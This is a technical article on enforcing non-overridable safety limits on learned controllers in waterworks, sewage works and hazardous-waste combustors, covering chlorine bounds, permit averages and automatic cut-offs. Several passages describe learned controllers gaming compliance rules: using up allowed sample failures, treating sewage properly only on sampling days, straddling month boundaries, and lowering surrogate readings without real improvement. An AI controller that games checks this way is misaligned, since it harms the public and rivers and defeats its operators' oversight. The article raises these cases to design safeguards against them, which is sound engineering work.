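# Non-overridable safety limits on learned controllers in water treatment and process plants

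## What a learned controller does in a plant and what makes a limit non-overridable

In waterworks, sewage works and chemical plants, instruments measure flows, temperatures and concentrations, and industrial computers adjust pumps and valves in response. Engineers have usually written the rules for those adjustments by hand. A learned controller instead gets its rule by fitting data or by trial and error, and the rule may keep changing while the plant runs. Some plants now use learned controllers to set chemical doses, air flows and temperatures, mainly to save chemicals and energy.

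Nobody wrote down the rule that a learned controller follows, so engineers cannot read it to confirm that it never produces a dangerous dose. Designers therefore put bounds around the controller. A bound is non-overridable if something outside the controller enforces it and the controller can neither change nor bypass it. Much of what engineers and researchers call a constraint does not meet this definition.

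Regulators have long been wary of the practice. Under *Control systems*, guidance for major-hazard sites from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a learning system in direct control of a process counts as novel and needs an adequate assessment of its risks. The wording dates from the era of expert systems, but it also covers neural networks.

### A chlorine dose

In this example, with invented figures, a learned controller at a small drinking-water works sets the dose of sodium hypochlorite, a liquid source of chlorine, ahead of a 500-cubic-metre contact tank. Flow varies from 100 to 500 cubic metres an hour. The tank gives the chlorine time to inactivate pathogens. Some water takes short cuts through the tank, so engineers calculate the credited contact time by dividing the tank's volume by the flow and multiplying by a baffling factor, here 0.5.

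That gives a credited contact time of 30 minutes at full flow and 150 minutes at the lowest flow. Drinking-water rules measure disinfection by CT, the disinfectant concentration multiplied by the contact time, so water that leaves the tank with 1 milligram of chlorine per litre has a CT of 30 mg·min/L at full flow and 150 mg·min/L at the lowest. Because flow changes during the day, a dose that is enough at one hour may be too small at another.

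Too little chlorine leaves pathogens alive and too much breaches the chlorine limit, so this example is harder than many industrial ones. Closing the fuel valve usually makes a furnace safer, but stopping the hypochlorite pump while water still flows to customers replaces the risk of too much chlorine with the risk of live pathogens.

### The layers of plant control

The bottom layer consists of instruments and machinery such as flow meters, chlorine analysers, pumps and valves. The next layer joins them into control loops. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic loop in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology (the computing that runs physical plant). A sensor sends a measurement to a controller, the controller calculates a correction from the measurement and a target value called the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve or motor carries out the correction.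 The controller is often an industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). Most loops use a simple formula that combines the current gap between measurement and setpoint, the gap's accumulated total and its rate of change.

In the chlorine works, a loop in the PLC reads the flow meter and continuously adjusts the hypochlorite pump to hold the dose setpoint. One milligram per litre is one gram per cubic metre, so a dose of 1 mg/L takes 500 grams of chlorine an hour at the full flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, and 100 grams at the lowest flow of 100. If the pump kept delivering 500 grams an hour at the lowest flow, the water would receive 5 mg/L. This correction requires no learning. A slower feedback loop can then trim the dose according to the residual, which is the chlorine still present at the tank outlet.

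Supervisory control sits above the loops, collecting their data and sending them setpoints. At many plants, those setpoints come from an operator at a screen or from a fixed schedule.

Alarms come next, and they depend on people to respond. HSE assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, or one in a hundred where the alarms, instructions and training are exceptionally good.

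Interlocks act without an operator. Their fixed logic forces a defined action when a measured condition holds, whatever the controller outputs. HSE divides this group into trips and interlocks in a narrower sense. A trip acts once a measurement has passed its set value and normally stays tripped until somebody resets it. An interlock in the narrower sense blocks a hazardous action before it starts, whether an operator or the control system issued the command, and releases by itself when the condition clears.

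The top layer of protection is the safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and final devices, separate from normal control, that brings the plant to a safe state. Engineers design it to a safety integrity level (SIL), a band from 1 to 4 that specifies how reliably the function must work when needed. NIST notes that such systems are typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, but does not list waterworks. At a small waterworks, the last automatic barrier may well be an interlock in an ordinary PLC. Such an interlock is still subject to regulation, at least on British major-hazard sites. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* covers functions that cut risk by a factor of ten or less, below the SIL 1 threshold, and inspectors expect a clear specification, periodic testing and control over changes.

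### Where the learned controller sits

A learned controller usually takes over from the operator or the schedule in the supervisory layer, writing setpoints that the PLC loops carry out. Google's data-centre cooling controller also works at this level. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) recommend the same arrangement for well-understood processes, with proven regulatory controllers keeping the process stable while the learned controller optimises for economic objectives. They point out that standard learning methods do not by themselves provide closed-loop stability or accurate setpoint tracking, which conventional loops are designed to provide.

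There are also practical reasons for a learned controller to send setpoints to the control loops rather than move valves directly. Loops can cycle in milliseconds, and a large model on a remote server may not respond in time. If the learned controller crashes, the loop can hold its last setpoint or take one from a simple, trusted fallback controller. A PLC can also check a setpoint against a ceiling and a floor before acting on it, because a setpoint is a single number with a physical meaning, whereas individual valve movements are much harder to check.

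The loop is no protection in itself, though. It will hold a dangerous dose as steadily as a safe one.

Some designs depart from this arrangement and let the learner tune the loop. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory rig in which the learner adjusted the gains of a flow controller, which determine how hard it reacts to an error. It also reports a two-layer scheme for a bitumen separation vessel with a learned controller in both layers. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025), the learner adjusts the parameters of an operating recipe and of the linear controllers beneath it. A ceiling on the setpoint would not bound everything these learners can do, because a badly tuned loop can overshoot a reasonable setpoint. Whoever designs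 the limits therefore has to start by listing what the learner can write to.

### How the controller learns

Reinforcement learning gets most of the research attention. At each step the learner receives the state (a set of measurements), outputs an action, and receives a reward or, more often in process engineering, a cost. Training searches for a policy, a mapping from states to actions, with the lowest expected total cost over time. In the chlorine works, the state might include the flow, water temperature and outlet residual. The action would be a new dose setpoint, and the cost would combine chemical use with distance from a target residual. To learn which actions are good, the learner has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it has not yet recorded. On a live waterworks this would be experimenting on the public supply, so developers prefer to train on simulators or historical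 records.

The theory assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, but water leaving the contact tank now may have received its dose hours ago. The usual remedy is to add past measurements and actions to the state, as Bloor and colleagues report from work on a polymerisation reactor. They also describe a persistent gap between success in simulation and industrial use, although some full-scale plants now run learned controllers.

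Model predictive control, long established in the chemical industry, can also use a neural network for some or all of its process model. At each step, the controller uses the model to plan a series of actions, applies the first one and plans again. The calculation includes operating limits explicitly. Lawrence and colleagues count this as an advantage over reinforcement learning, whose handling of constraints they rated "immature" in 2024, especially for limits on the state of the process. But the controller relies on the model's predictions to keep the plan within those limits, so the plan may be unsafe when conditions move far from the training data.

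The newest candidates are agents that use a large language model to interpret data, decide and act. The US and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, advise in joint guidance that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. They expect language models to be used mostly in business systems, on data exported from the plant, and note that developers usually build in randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. Even for conventional machine learning, the output in their examples at the supervisory levels is an alert or a recommendation to an operator. A learned controller that writes setpoints unattended goes further, and the agencies recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop.

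### Three things called constraints

The supplier of a learned chlorine controller may say that it "respects a constraint" on the outlet concentration. This could mean that the reward includes a penalty for violating the limit, that the controller meets the limit on average in training, or that a separate device enforces it.

With a penalty, the developer adds a term to the cost:

total cost = operating cost + β × max(0, c − κ)

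Here c is the quantity of concern, κ is its threshold, and β sets the penalty for exceeding it. The penalty discourages a breach but does not forbid it, so the optimal policy is to breach the threshold whenever doing so saves more than the penalty. Bloor and colleagues warn that suitable values of β can be hard to find and that the method does not guarantee strict compliance. Even with a very high β, the policy may still act wrongly in conditions that training never covered.

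*Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) describes controllers that adjust chlorine injections every five minutes at five booster stations in a simulated pipe network. Violations of the chlorine bounds are one of five objectives, along with infection risk, chemical cost, evenness across the network and smoothness of dosing. Treating violations as an objective is a sensible way to compare policies in a simulator, but it doesn't prevent a controller from violating the bounds.

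An average constraint still limits only the average, even though it looks stricter. The developer asks for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that keep the expected total of some second quantity below a threshold. One common method automatically raises β during training for as long as the average is too high. Suppose the second quantity is hours above the chlorine limit and the threshold is one hour a month. A policy that stays within the limit for eleven months and overdoses the town's water for twelve hours in the twelfth meets the constraint exactly. Bloor and colleagues call constraints in expectation "typically insufficient for most engineering systems".

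A tighter version, the chance constraint, requires the process to stay within bounds at each step with at least a stated probability. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day, so 99 per cent compliance at each step still allows nearly three breaching steps a day on average. Some researchers add a safety margin inside the algorithm, computed from the model's uncertainty, which helps provided the uncertainty estimate is sound.

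A bound outside the learner works the same way whether training went well or badly. The PLC compares the proposed dose with a ceiling and, if the dose is higher, uses the ceiling. The bound can still fail, because relays stick and analysers drift, so engineers also give its reliability as a probability. But that probability describes a simple device that people can test and retest.

Some methods fall in between. Bloor and colleagues cite one that solves a small optimisation problem at every step so the learner selects only actions within known limits. This can be a hard constraint mathematically, but it runs in the same software as the learner, so a faulty update could remove both.

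Bloor and colleagues classify safety claims in two ways that help in reading a supplier's documents. The first is by strength: statistical safety means that the constraints hold in expectation, and hard safety means that they hold at every time step. The second is by whether the claim covers training, when the learner explores, or only deployment, when the policy has settled. They judge that process plants typically need hard safety in both phases, while standard constrained learning mainly offers statistical safety for the settled policy. Standard constrained learning falls even further short for a controller that keeps learning in service, because its training phase never ends.

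### Four tests for a non-overridable limit

A limit is non-overridable with respect to a learned controller if it passes all of these:

1. Something outside the learner enforces it.
2. The learner has no write access to it.
3. It acts whatever the learner outputs.
4. People can change it only by a controlled procedure.

The first test is independence. HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system. For risk calculations, it treats control-system failure as a possible cause of a hazard and doesn't count the control system as protection against that hazard. It accepts no claim that a control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, about eleven years, and expects operating experience or reliability data to support the claimed rate. A learned policy that changed last week has little of either. Code that limits the dose from inside the learner's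 own program therefore fails this test, even if the code is correct.

A learned controller that can rescale the analyser signal or switch the PLC into another mode can change the effective limit without changing its stored value, so these permissions also count as write access to the limit. The cyber-security agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant network and keep no standing inbound connection. A controller that writes setpoints from outside the network needs an inbound path, and the safest one carries only the setpoint.

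A non-overridable limit must hold whatever the learned controller outputs, including impossible values, a value that has not changed for six hours, or no output at all. An alarm does not meet this requirement because it depends on a person to act. Neither does any scheme that averages the controller's output with the limit.

The fourth test is about staff, contractors and suppliers. HSE expects a site to prevent unauthorised modifications, verify authorised ones, and authorise, record and review every override. People will sometimes need to suspend a limit, for instance to calibrate an analyser, so a "non-overridable" limit is one that the learned controller cannot override, though the plant's engineers can. A dose ceiling that any operator can retype at the screen fails this test, although it passes the first three.

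A limit can pass all four and still leave a hazard uncovered. Suppose the chlorine works has a well-protected ceiling on the dose setpoint, and the learned controller requests 1 mg/L, well below it. The flow meter sticks at 500 cubic metres an hour while the true flow drops to 100. The PLC keeps pumping chlorine for the higher flow, so the water receives 5 mg/L. The ceiling doesn't act because the setpoint is still 1 mg/L. Catching this fault requires a limit on the measured chlorine, and the position of the analyser matters a great deal. At the reduced flow, an analyser at the tank outlet would show little of the overdose for the first two and a half hours.

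## Turning discharge permits and drinking-water rules into numerical bounds

The stuck flow meter shows why the chlorine works needs a limit on measured chlorine as well as on the dose. That limit could come from a discharge permit or drinking-water rule, but a PLC compares a current measurement with a fixed number, and legal limits are rarely written that way. They may apply to a monthly or yearly average, to 95 per cent of the samples, to the percentage of a pollutant that the plant removes, or to a laboratory result that arrives days after the water has left.

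### How the rules express their limits

Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a discharge permit for a continuous discharge normally states a daily maximum and a monthly average, or a weekly and a monthly average for public sewage works. The monthly average is the mean of the daily discharges measured in a calendar month. A works that samples once a week has four or five values to average, and its staff know the result only when the month is over.

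The European Union's recast Urban Wastewater Treatment Directive (2024/3019) sets limits in several forms. The limits for nitrogen and phosphorus are annual means. A plant serving 10,000 to 150,000 population equivalents (one is roughly the load from one person) must keep total nitrogen to 10 mg/L and total phosphorus to 0.7 mg/L, or remove 80 per cent of the nitrogen and 87.5 per cent of the phosphorus. Larger plants must keep nitrogen to 8 mg/L and phosphorus to 0.5 mg/L, or remove 80 per cent and 90 per cent respectively.

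According to a European Parliament summary, nutrient removal will extend to all plants of 150,000 population equivalents or more by the end of 2039, and to those of 10,000 or more by 2045, with some exceptions. Limits from the 1991 directive continue to apply in the meantime, so a designer has to check which limits currently apply to a given plant.

The directive allows a limited number of samples each year to fail its standard for organic pollution. The standard is a biochemical oxygen demand (BOD) of at most 25 mg/L or a reduction of 70 to 90 per cent, where BOD is the oxygen that microbes consume over five days while breaking down the organic matter in a sample. A works that samples weekly may fail up to five of its 52 samples a year. Under normal operating conditions, a failing sample may not exceed 50 mg/L, twice the concentration limit. Each sample covers 24 hours, and extreme values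 caused by heavy rain do not count.

These allowances suit a plant whose operators try to comply and occasionally fail, but they are risky as instructions to an optimiser. If a developer writes the compliance rule itself into the controller's objective, the optimal policy may well use all five allowed failures every year. The cold-weather exemptions create a similar risk. When the biological reactor's effluent is below 12 °C, an operator may exclude nitrogen samples from the annual mean after demonstrating that this does no environmental harm and that compliance would take excessive cost or energy. Below 5 °C, the operator may exclude them without that demonstration. Training a controller on the annual mean alone does not reward nitrogen removal on days when samples are excluded, so the plant needs a separate winter bound.

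A percentage limit requires measuring the concentration at both the inlet and the outlet. If a works must remove 80 per cent of its nitrogen, the outlet may contain up to 10 mg/L when the sewage arrives with 50 mg/L, but only 6 mg/L when it arrives with 30 mg/L. The two readings must come from the same water, which may take a day or more to pass through the plant, so the PLC has to store each inlet reading and compare it with a later one at the outlet. An inlet analyser that reads 10 per cent high also raises the calculated limit by 10 per cent. Because the directive accepts either the concentration or the percentage for nitrogen, a designer can avoid most of these problems by enforcing the concentration limit, provided the plant can meet it.

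The directive now also requires some plants to remove 80 per cent of drug residues and other micropollutants, averaged over at least six substances such as the painkiller diclofenac. Any time-based samples run for 48 hours. A PLC cannot enforce this requirement directly, so the designer has to bound something the plant can control, such as an ozone dose.

Drinking-water rules add percentiles and durations. Under the eCFR's *Filtration and Disinfection*, the US treatment rules for surface water, a plant with slow sand filters must keep turbidity, the cloudiness of the water, at or below 1 turbidity unit (NTU) in at least 95 per cent of each month's measurements, and it must never exceed 5 NTU. With a reading every four hours, a 30-day month has 180 readings, so nine may exceed 1 NTU, which represents about 36 hours. A designer can program the 5 NTU maximum directly into a PLC. For the 95 per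 cent requirement, the designer must either add a counter or treat 1 NTU as the limit at all times.

In the same regulations, the paragraph on conventional filters still gives a turbidity limit of 0.5 NTU for 95 per cent of measurements, but the limits that apply to those filters have been in other sections since 2002 for larger systems and 2005 for smaller ones. Someone copying the number from that paragraph could therefore set the wrong bound. Whoever writes a bound into a PLC should record the section and date of the rule it comes from.

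### Working back from a permit to an operating average

Suppose a sewage works has an ammonia permit with a daily maximum of 6.2 mg/L and a monthly average limit of 3.1 mg/L, and takes four samples a month. Its controller should aim for an average below 3.1 mg/L, because results vary and a works that aimed for 3.1 would break the monthly limit in a large share of months.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has recommended a statistical method to permit writers since 1991, and an operator can run it in reverse. The permit writer starts with the concentration the river can take, works out the long-term average the plant must achieve, and multiplies that average to get the permit limits. The operator starts with the permit limits and divides to get the long-term average.

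The method treats the daily concentrations as lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow the bell-shaped normal curve. This usually suits treated sewage, since a concentration cannot fall below zero but can occasionally go very high. The only other input is the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the daily maximum, the method takes the value that 99 per cent of days stay below:

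σ² = ln(1 + CV²)

daily limit ÷ long-term average = exp(2.326σ − σ²/2)

The 2.326 is the 99th percentile of the standard normal curve. For the monthly average the method uses the 95th percentile, 1.645, and averaging four samples reduces the variation:

σ₄² = ln(1 + CV²/4)

monthly limit ÷ long-term average = exp(1.645σ₄ − σ₄²/2)

With a CV of 0.6, σ is 0.555 and σ₄ is 0.294, which gives multipliers of 3.11 for the daily limit and 1.55 for the monthly limit. The daily limit of 6.2 mg/L divided by 3.11 and the monthly limit of 3.1 mg/L divided by 1.55 both give a long-term average of about 2.0 mg/L.

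Now suppose that a learned controller halves the variation.

| Coefficient of variation | Daily multiplier | Monthly multiplier | Average allowed by the daily limit | Average allowed by the monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.11 | 1.55 | 2.0 mg/L | 2.0 mg/L |
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.26 | 3.3 mg/L | 2.45 mg/L |

The lower of the two averages governs, so the works can now run at 2.45 mg/L instead of 2.0. Removing ammonia requires blowing air, which uses electricity, so running 23 per cent higher saves money. A large part of the commercial case for better control is that steadier operation lets a plant run closer to its limit without exceeding it more often.

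The gain lasts only as long as the variation stays low. If the CV returns to 0.6 while the target is still 2.45 mg/L, the chance of breaking the monthly limit rises from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, and the chance of exceeding the daily limit on a given day rises to about 2.5 per cent. Retraining, a fouled sensor or a new factory on the sewer could each bring the old variation back.

Switching to the fallback controller could also raise the variation, since the fallback probably controls ammonia no better than the plant did before. If it keeps the target of 2.45, the plant will have its old variation and its new, higher average. The fallback should therefore have its own target of 2.0. While the learned controller is running, fixed logic outside it can calculate the CV from recent measurements and lower the target if the variation rises. The EPA's older *Technical Guidance Manual for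 Performing Waste Load Allocations* also treats variation as part of the specification, advising that advanced treatment plants be built to meet both the long-term average and the chosen variability.

Even an average of 2.0 mg/L leaves a 5 per cent chance of breaking the monthly limit, which becomes a 46 per cent chance of at least one violation in twelve months if the months are independent. That risk may be reasonable for a permit writer setting a limit, but few operators would choose it as a target. Replacing 1.645 with 2.326 in the monthly formula cuts the chance to 1 per cent a month and lowers the average to about 1.64 mg/L. The right percentile depends on the consequences of a violation, so the operator should choose it on that basis rather than reuse the one from the permit calculation.

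The monthly formula also assumes that the four samples are independent. If a learned controller repeats the same error for a month, all four may be high, and averaging them then does little to reduce the variation. If the samples are perfectly correlated, the monthly multiplier at a CV of 0.6 is 2.13 instead of 1.55, and the permitted average is only 1.45 mg/L. An engineer can check for this by calculating the correlation between consecutive weekly results, and should repeat the check whenever the policy changes.

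### Keeping an average as a running budget

The long-term average is a planning figure. During the month, the plant can treat the limit as a budget and keep account of what remains. If L is the limit, N the number of days in the period and k the number already past, the average allowed over the remaining days is:

(N × L − total of the daily values so far) ÷ (N − k)

If a permit limits average ammonia to 3.1 mg/L over 30 days, the daily values can total at most 93 mg/L. After twenty days at 3.5 mg/L, which total 70, the last ten days can average at most 2.3 mg/L. The controller cannot directly set ammonia, which is a result of the treatment, so the limit has to work through something the controller does set. If measured ammonia stays above 2.3 mg/L, fixed logic might raise the minimum oxygen setpoint until ammonia falls.

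A budget can become impossible to meet before it runs out, because each plant has a lowest ammonia concentration it can reach. If that is 1.5 mg/L, the last ten days will use at least 15 of the 93, so the first twenty cannot average more than 3.9 mg/L. The average over the first twenty-five days cannot exceed 3.42 mg/L. The bacteria that remove ammonia grow slowly and the plant takes time to recover, so the logic has to act before the average reaches these limits.

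The plant's own budget may differ from the legal one because the US definition averages only the measured days. Under that definition, three weekly samples of 3.5 mg/L would leave 1.9 mg/L for the fourth. A controller that takes the day of the week as an input and has the official sample results in its objective function could learn to treat the sewage properly on sampling days only. As a safeguard, the plant can use online analysers to keep a second budget that counts every day, which removes the advantage of doing so.

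Calendar-month averages leave another loophole where one month meets the next. Suppose the works runs at 2.0 mg/L for the first twenty days. It has 53 mg/L-days of its budget left, so it can run at 5.3 mg/L for the last ten. If it continues at 5.3 mg/L for the first ten days of the next month and then drops back to 2.0, both months average exactly 3.1 mg/L, but the river has received 5.3 mg/L for twenty days in a row. A cost-minimising controller could find this pattern if electricity were expensive in those weeks. A rolling budget over the last thirty days would have prevented it, because the thirty days ending with the high discharge average 4.2 mg/L.

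Neither kind of budget protects a river from a short peak, and at high concentrations ammonia can kill fish within hours. The works could discharge 2.1 mg/L on twenty-nine days and 32 mg/L on the thirtieth and still meet the monthly average. The daily maximum of 6.2 mg/L rules out a whole day at 32, but if the works measures its daily value from a 24-hour composite sample, that value is also an average. Two hours at 50 mg/L and twenty-two at 2.0 mg/L would average 6.0 mg/L and meet the daily limit.

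The plant therefore needs a short-term ceiling as well as the budget, with the stricter of the two applying at any moment. The permit may not specify this ceiling. The designer can start from what the river tolerates over an hour, allowing for dilution at low river flow.

### Surrogates for what the plant cannot measure online

A BOD result takes at least five days because the sample has to sit in the dark at 20 °C for five days. A controller that acts every five minutes will have made 1,440 decisions by then. The plant therefore has to enforce its limit on a surrogate that it can measure faster and that staff can relate to the legal quantity.

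The European directive allows a works to test for total organic carbon or total oxygen demand instead of BOD if it can establish a relationship between BOD and the substitute. Staff do this by measuring both in the same samples and fitting a line. The points always scatter around the line, so the designer has to subtract a margin for the scatter from the limit.

If estimates of BOD from organic carbon have a standard error of 3 mg/L, for instance, the true value will be above a limit of 25 mg/L about half the time when the estimate is 25 mg/L. To be 95 per cent sure of meeting the limit, the plant should act when the estimate reaches 25 − 1.645 × 3, or about 20 mg/L. This margin covers only the scatter around the fitted line, so engineers also need to allow for the analyser's error and the plant's response time when they choose the trip point.

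The fitted line can also become inaccurate. A brewery and a chemical works can discharge the same amount of organic carbon with very different oxygen demands, so the relationship changes when the mix of businesses on the sewer changes. A learned controller may also move the plant into conditions that the paired samples never covered. If its training objective penalises high surrogate readings, training will favour any action that lowers them, whether or not BOD falls as well. Staff should keep taking paired samples after the controller starts operating, and take more after each policy update.

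For pathogens, the law uses surrogates. Nobody can continuously count the parasite *Giardia* in treated water, and the US rules set treatment requirements for it, and for viruses and *Legionella*, instead of maximum concentrations. The surrogate for disinfection is CT, the disinfectant concentration multiplied by the contact time. An analyser measures the concentration, but the time is partly an estimate. In the chlorine works, the baffling factor of 0.5 gives 30 minutes of contact at full flow. If the true factor were 0.4, the water would get only 24 minutes, and a CT calculated as 19 mg·min/L would actually be about 15. Engineers could not detect this error with a chlorine analyser, but they could with a tracer test, in which they add a harmless substance at the inlet and time its arrival at the outlet.

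Chlorine is easy to measure online, but the legal minimum for monitoring is not enough for a learned controller. The US rules require continuous monitoring where water enters the distribution system, with a calibration check against a hand-taken sample at least every five days unless the state approves another protocol. If the monitor fails, staff may instead take a sample every four hours for up to five working days. Systems serving 3,300 people or fewer may always rely on one to four samples a day. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 48 decisions in four hours, and a PLC cannot enforce a limit on the chlorine residual without a current measurement. A small works that legally operates without a continuous analyser would have to install one before it could bound a learned controller in this way. If the analyser fails, the works should switch to the fallback controller, even though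 the law lets it keep supplying water.

### The lower bound on chlorine

US rules require treatment to remove or inactivate 99.9 per cent of *Giardia* cysts, a thousandfold reduction that engineers call 3-log. In a works that filters its water, filtration and disinfection must achieve this together, and the state decides whether they do. The Ohio Administrative Code (2020), for example, tabulates the inactivation that disinfection must still provide when the filters are working properly. For the chlorine works, we assume that the regulator credits the filters with 2.5-log, leaving 0.5-log to the chlorine, and that the water is never colder than 10 °C and its pH never above 7.0.

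The eCFR lists a required CT of 114 mg·min/L for the full 3-log inactivation at 10 °C, pH 7.0 and a chlorine residual of 1.2 mg/L. The table is part of the rules for unfiltered supplies, which must achieve all three logs by disinfection, but states use the same chemistry for filtered supplies. Required CT is proportional to the number of logs, as the half-log columns in the State of Oregon's *Water System Training Course* show, so 0.5-log inactivation needs a sixth of 114, or 19 mg·min/L.

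Contact time at full flow is 30 minutes, and 19 ÷ 30 is 0.633. The water leaving the tank must therefore contain at least 0.63 mg/L of chlorine. (Strictly, 0.63 × 30 is 18.9, so a programmer who can enter only two decimals should enter 0.64.)

Using the 1.2 mg/L row is a little conservative for lower residuals, because the required CT increases slightly with the residual. In the 0.6 mg/L row, the 3-log figure is only 107, a sixth of which is 17.8. A CT of 19 is therefore sufficient for every residual up to 1.2 mg/L. Above that, the required CT rises to about 23 at 3.0 mg/L, but at full flow a residual of 1.2 mg/L already provides a CT of 36.

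The designer should check virus inactivation separately, because the table's figure of more than 99.99 per cent applies to the full 3-log CT values, not to a sixth of them. Free chlorine inactivates viruses more readily than it does *Giardia*, so the *Giardia* value will normally govern.

The bound depends heavily on temperature and pH. The following figures all assume 0.5-log inactivation, 30 minutes of contact and the 1.2 mg/L row:

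| Water temperature | Lowest residual at pH 7.0 | Lowest residual at pH 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 0.84 mg/L | 1.02 mg/L |
| 10 °C | 0.63 mg/L | 0.76 mg/L |
| 15 °C | 0.42 mg/L | 0.51 mg/L |

If the water cooled to 5 °C, a residual of 0.63 mg/L would provide about a quarter less CT than needed. The works can either set a fixed bound for the worst conditions it will meet or have the PLC look up the bound from measured temperature and pH. A lookup saves chlorine in summer, but it relies on extra instruments that can fail. It also lets a learned controller that adjusts pH change its own limit.

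The designer has the same choice with flow. Contact time in minutes is 15,000 divided by the flow in cubic metres an hour, so the lowest residual could follow the flow:

lowest residual = 19 × flow ÷ 15,000

At 300 cubic metres an hour this gives 0.38 mg/L. At 100 it gives 0.13 mg/L, but the law also forbids the residual in water entering the distribution system from staying below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. If the flow meter stuck at 100 while the true flow rose to 500, a bound calculated from the meter reading would allow 0.2 mg/L when 0.63 is required. A fixed bound of 0.63 mg/L avoids this error and matches the US practice of calculating CT at the day's peak hourly flow, though it uses some extra chlorine at night. It is sufficient only up to 500 cubic metres an hour, so the flow must also be kept from exceeding that rate. At 600, the contact time would be 25 minutes and the lowest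 permitted residual 0.76 mg/L.

The four-hour allowance is a poor bound by itself. At full flow, a residual of 0.2 mg/L for 30 minutes gives a CT of 6, less than a third of the 19 required. A controller that let the residual dip below 0.2 mg/L for three hours every afternoon would comply with the rule but supply badly disinfected water each time. Some US systems have a separate legal duty to cut off the supply automatically at 0.2 mg/L.

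These figures are for the chlorine residual at the tank outlet, not the dose. Organic matter and other substances in the water consume some of the chlorine on the way through, so the dose must exceed 0.63 mg/L by an amount that changes with the source water. A floor of 0.63 mg/L on the dose setpoint would be easy to program but would not guarantee disinfection.

### The upper bound on chlorine

The US maximum for chlorine in drinking water is 4.0 mg/L, according to J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024), a compliance publisher's copy of the rule. The compliance rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2007) applies this limit to a running annual average, which the system recalculates each quarter from the monthly averages of its samples, so the limit is not a ceiling on individual readings that an engineer could put straight into a PLC. J. J. Keller's *Compliance requirements*,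 a copy of the current rule, adds that every sample counts, including any beyond the required minimum. In the first year of monitoring, a single quarter can put a system in breach if it is high enough to push the annual average over the limit regardless of later results.

An annual average permits very large excursions. If the monthly average is 1.0 mg/L for eleven months and 37 mg/L in the twelfth, the annual average is 4.0 mg/L and the system complies. No human operator would run a plant at 37 mg/L for a month, but a learned controller with a faulty input might do so for several hours, which would barely change the annual average.

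A plant may therefore choose to treat 4.0 mg/L as an instantaneous cap, as the chlorine works does. This is stricter than the law, and the safety documents should record it as the plant's own decision. Otherwise somebody may later relax the cap because the regulation allows it, or report every brief excursion as a legal violation. An average cannot exceed 4.0 mg/L if no single value does, so the cap guarantees compliance with the annual average limit as long as nobody adds more chlorine further down the network.

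Capping the chlorine residual at 4.0 mg/L does not guarantee compliance with the limits on disinfection by-products. Chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water to form trihalomethanes and haloacetic acids, and the eCFR's *General requirements* limits the running annual average of both at each sampling location. Laboratories measure them, typically every quarter, so no interlock can act on them directly. More chlorine and longer contact generally produce more by-products, and a plant with a lot of organic matter in its source water may exceed these limits with a residual well below 4.0 mg/L. Its engineers would then use their own sampling records to set a lower cap, or keep a fixed cap and also limit the running average residual.

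At the chlorine works, by-products are low enough for the cap to stay at 4.0 mg/L, so the chlorine residual at the tank outlet must remain between 0.63 and 4.0 mg/L. The trip points must be set inside that range because the analyser has some error and the water takes time to reach the analyser.

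## Laws that require an automatic cut-off or restrict what a learning system may change

The chlorine works had to derive its own bounds, and its engineers must also decide what happens when the water reaches one. For plants that burn hazardous waste, US law specifies how the operator derives the bounds and requires equipment that automatically cuts off the waste feed when the plant crosses one. European law requires a similar interlock on waste incinerators, and two newer European laws deal directly with learning systems.

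### From a performance test to an automatic cut-off

The US rule covers incinerators, cement kilns, boilers and other plants that burn hazardous waste. Its operating requirements are in 40 CFR 63.1206 (*When and how must you comply with the standards and operating requirements?*), and the method for setting the limits is in 40 CFR 63.1209 (*What are the monitoring requirements?*). After a review, EPA kept the existing emission standards and added some for hydrogen fluoride and hydrogen cyanide (*National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants from Hazardous Waste Combustors*, 2026).

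Operators cannot measure most of the regulated pollutants continuously, so the rule limits operating conditions that instruments can measure. Dioxin results, for example, come from a laboratory. The operator first runs a performance test, burning waste at the extreme end of normal conditions while testers measure the stack emissions. If the plant meets the standards, the test conditions become its operating parameter limits, which include a minimum combustion chamber temperature, a maximum flue-gas flow and a maximum waste feed rate.

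The minimum temperature is the average of the test runs' average temperatures. The limits for gas flow and feed rate are each the average of the highest hourly averages from each run. If separate tests give different limits for the same parameter, the stricter one applies. During operation, the plant must check each instrument at least every 15 seconds and record an average at least every minute. For most of these limits, it must compare the average of the last 60 one-minute values with the limit.

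The cut-off must stop the waste feed immediately when the plant crosses an operating limit, a continuously monitored emission standard or the allowed chamber pressure. It must also act when an instrument or any component of the cut-off fails, and when an operating instrument reaches the top of its range. The eCFR's *Definitions and acronyms used in this subpart* counts the valves, actuator, sensor and data manager as parts of the cut-off, so a crash of the computer that calculates the averages should also stop the feed.

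An instrument at the top of its range is dangerous because the true value could be far higher. If a carbon monoxide analyser with a range of 3,000 parts per million reaches that value for a one-minute average, the plant must therefore record 10,000. That minute alone adds 167 parts per million to the hourly average, which exceeds an incinerator's hourly limit of 100.

Waste already in the chamber continues to burn after the cut-off. The plant must keep sending the resulting gas through its pollution controls, and it may not restart the feed until the monitored values are back within their limits. Operators may take up to a minute to gradually shut off a pumpable waste feed, except when the trigger was low chamber temperature, excessive feed rate or a limit on the firing system. In those cases the feed must stop at once.

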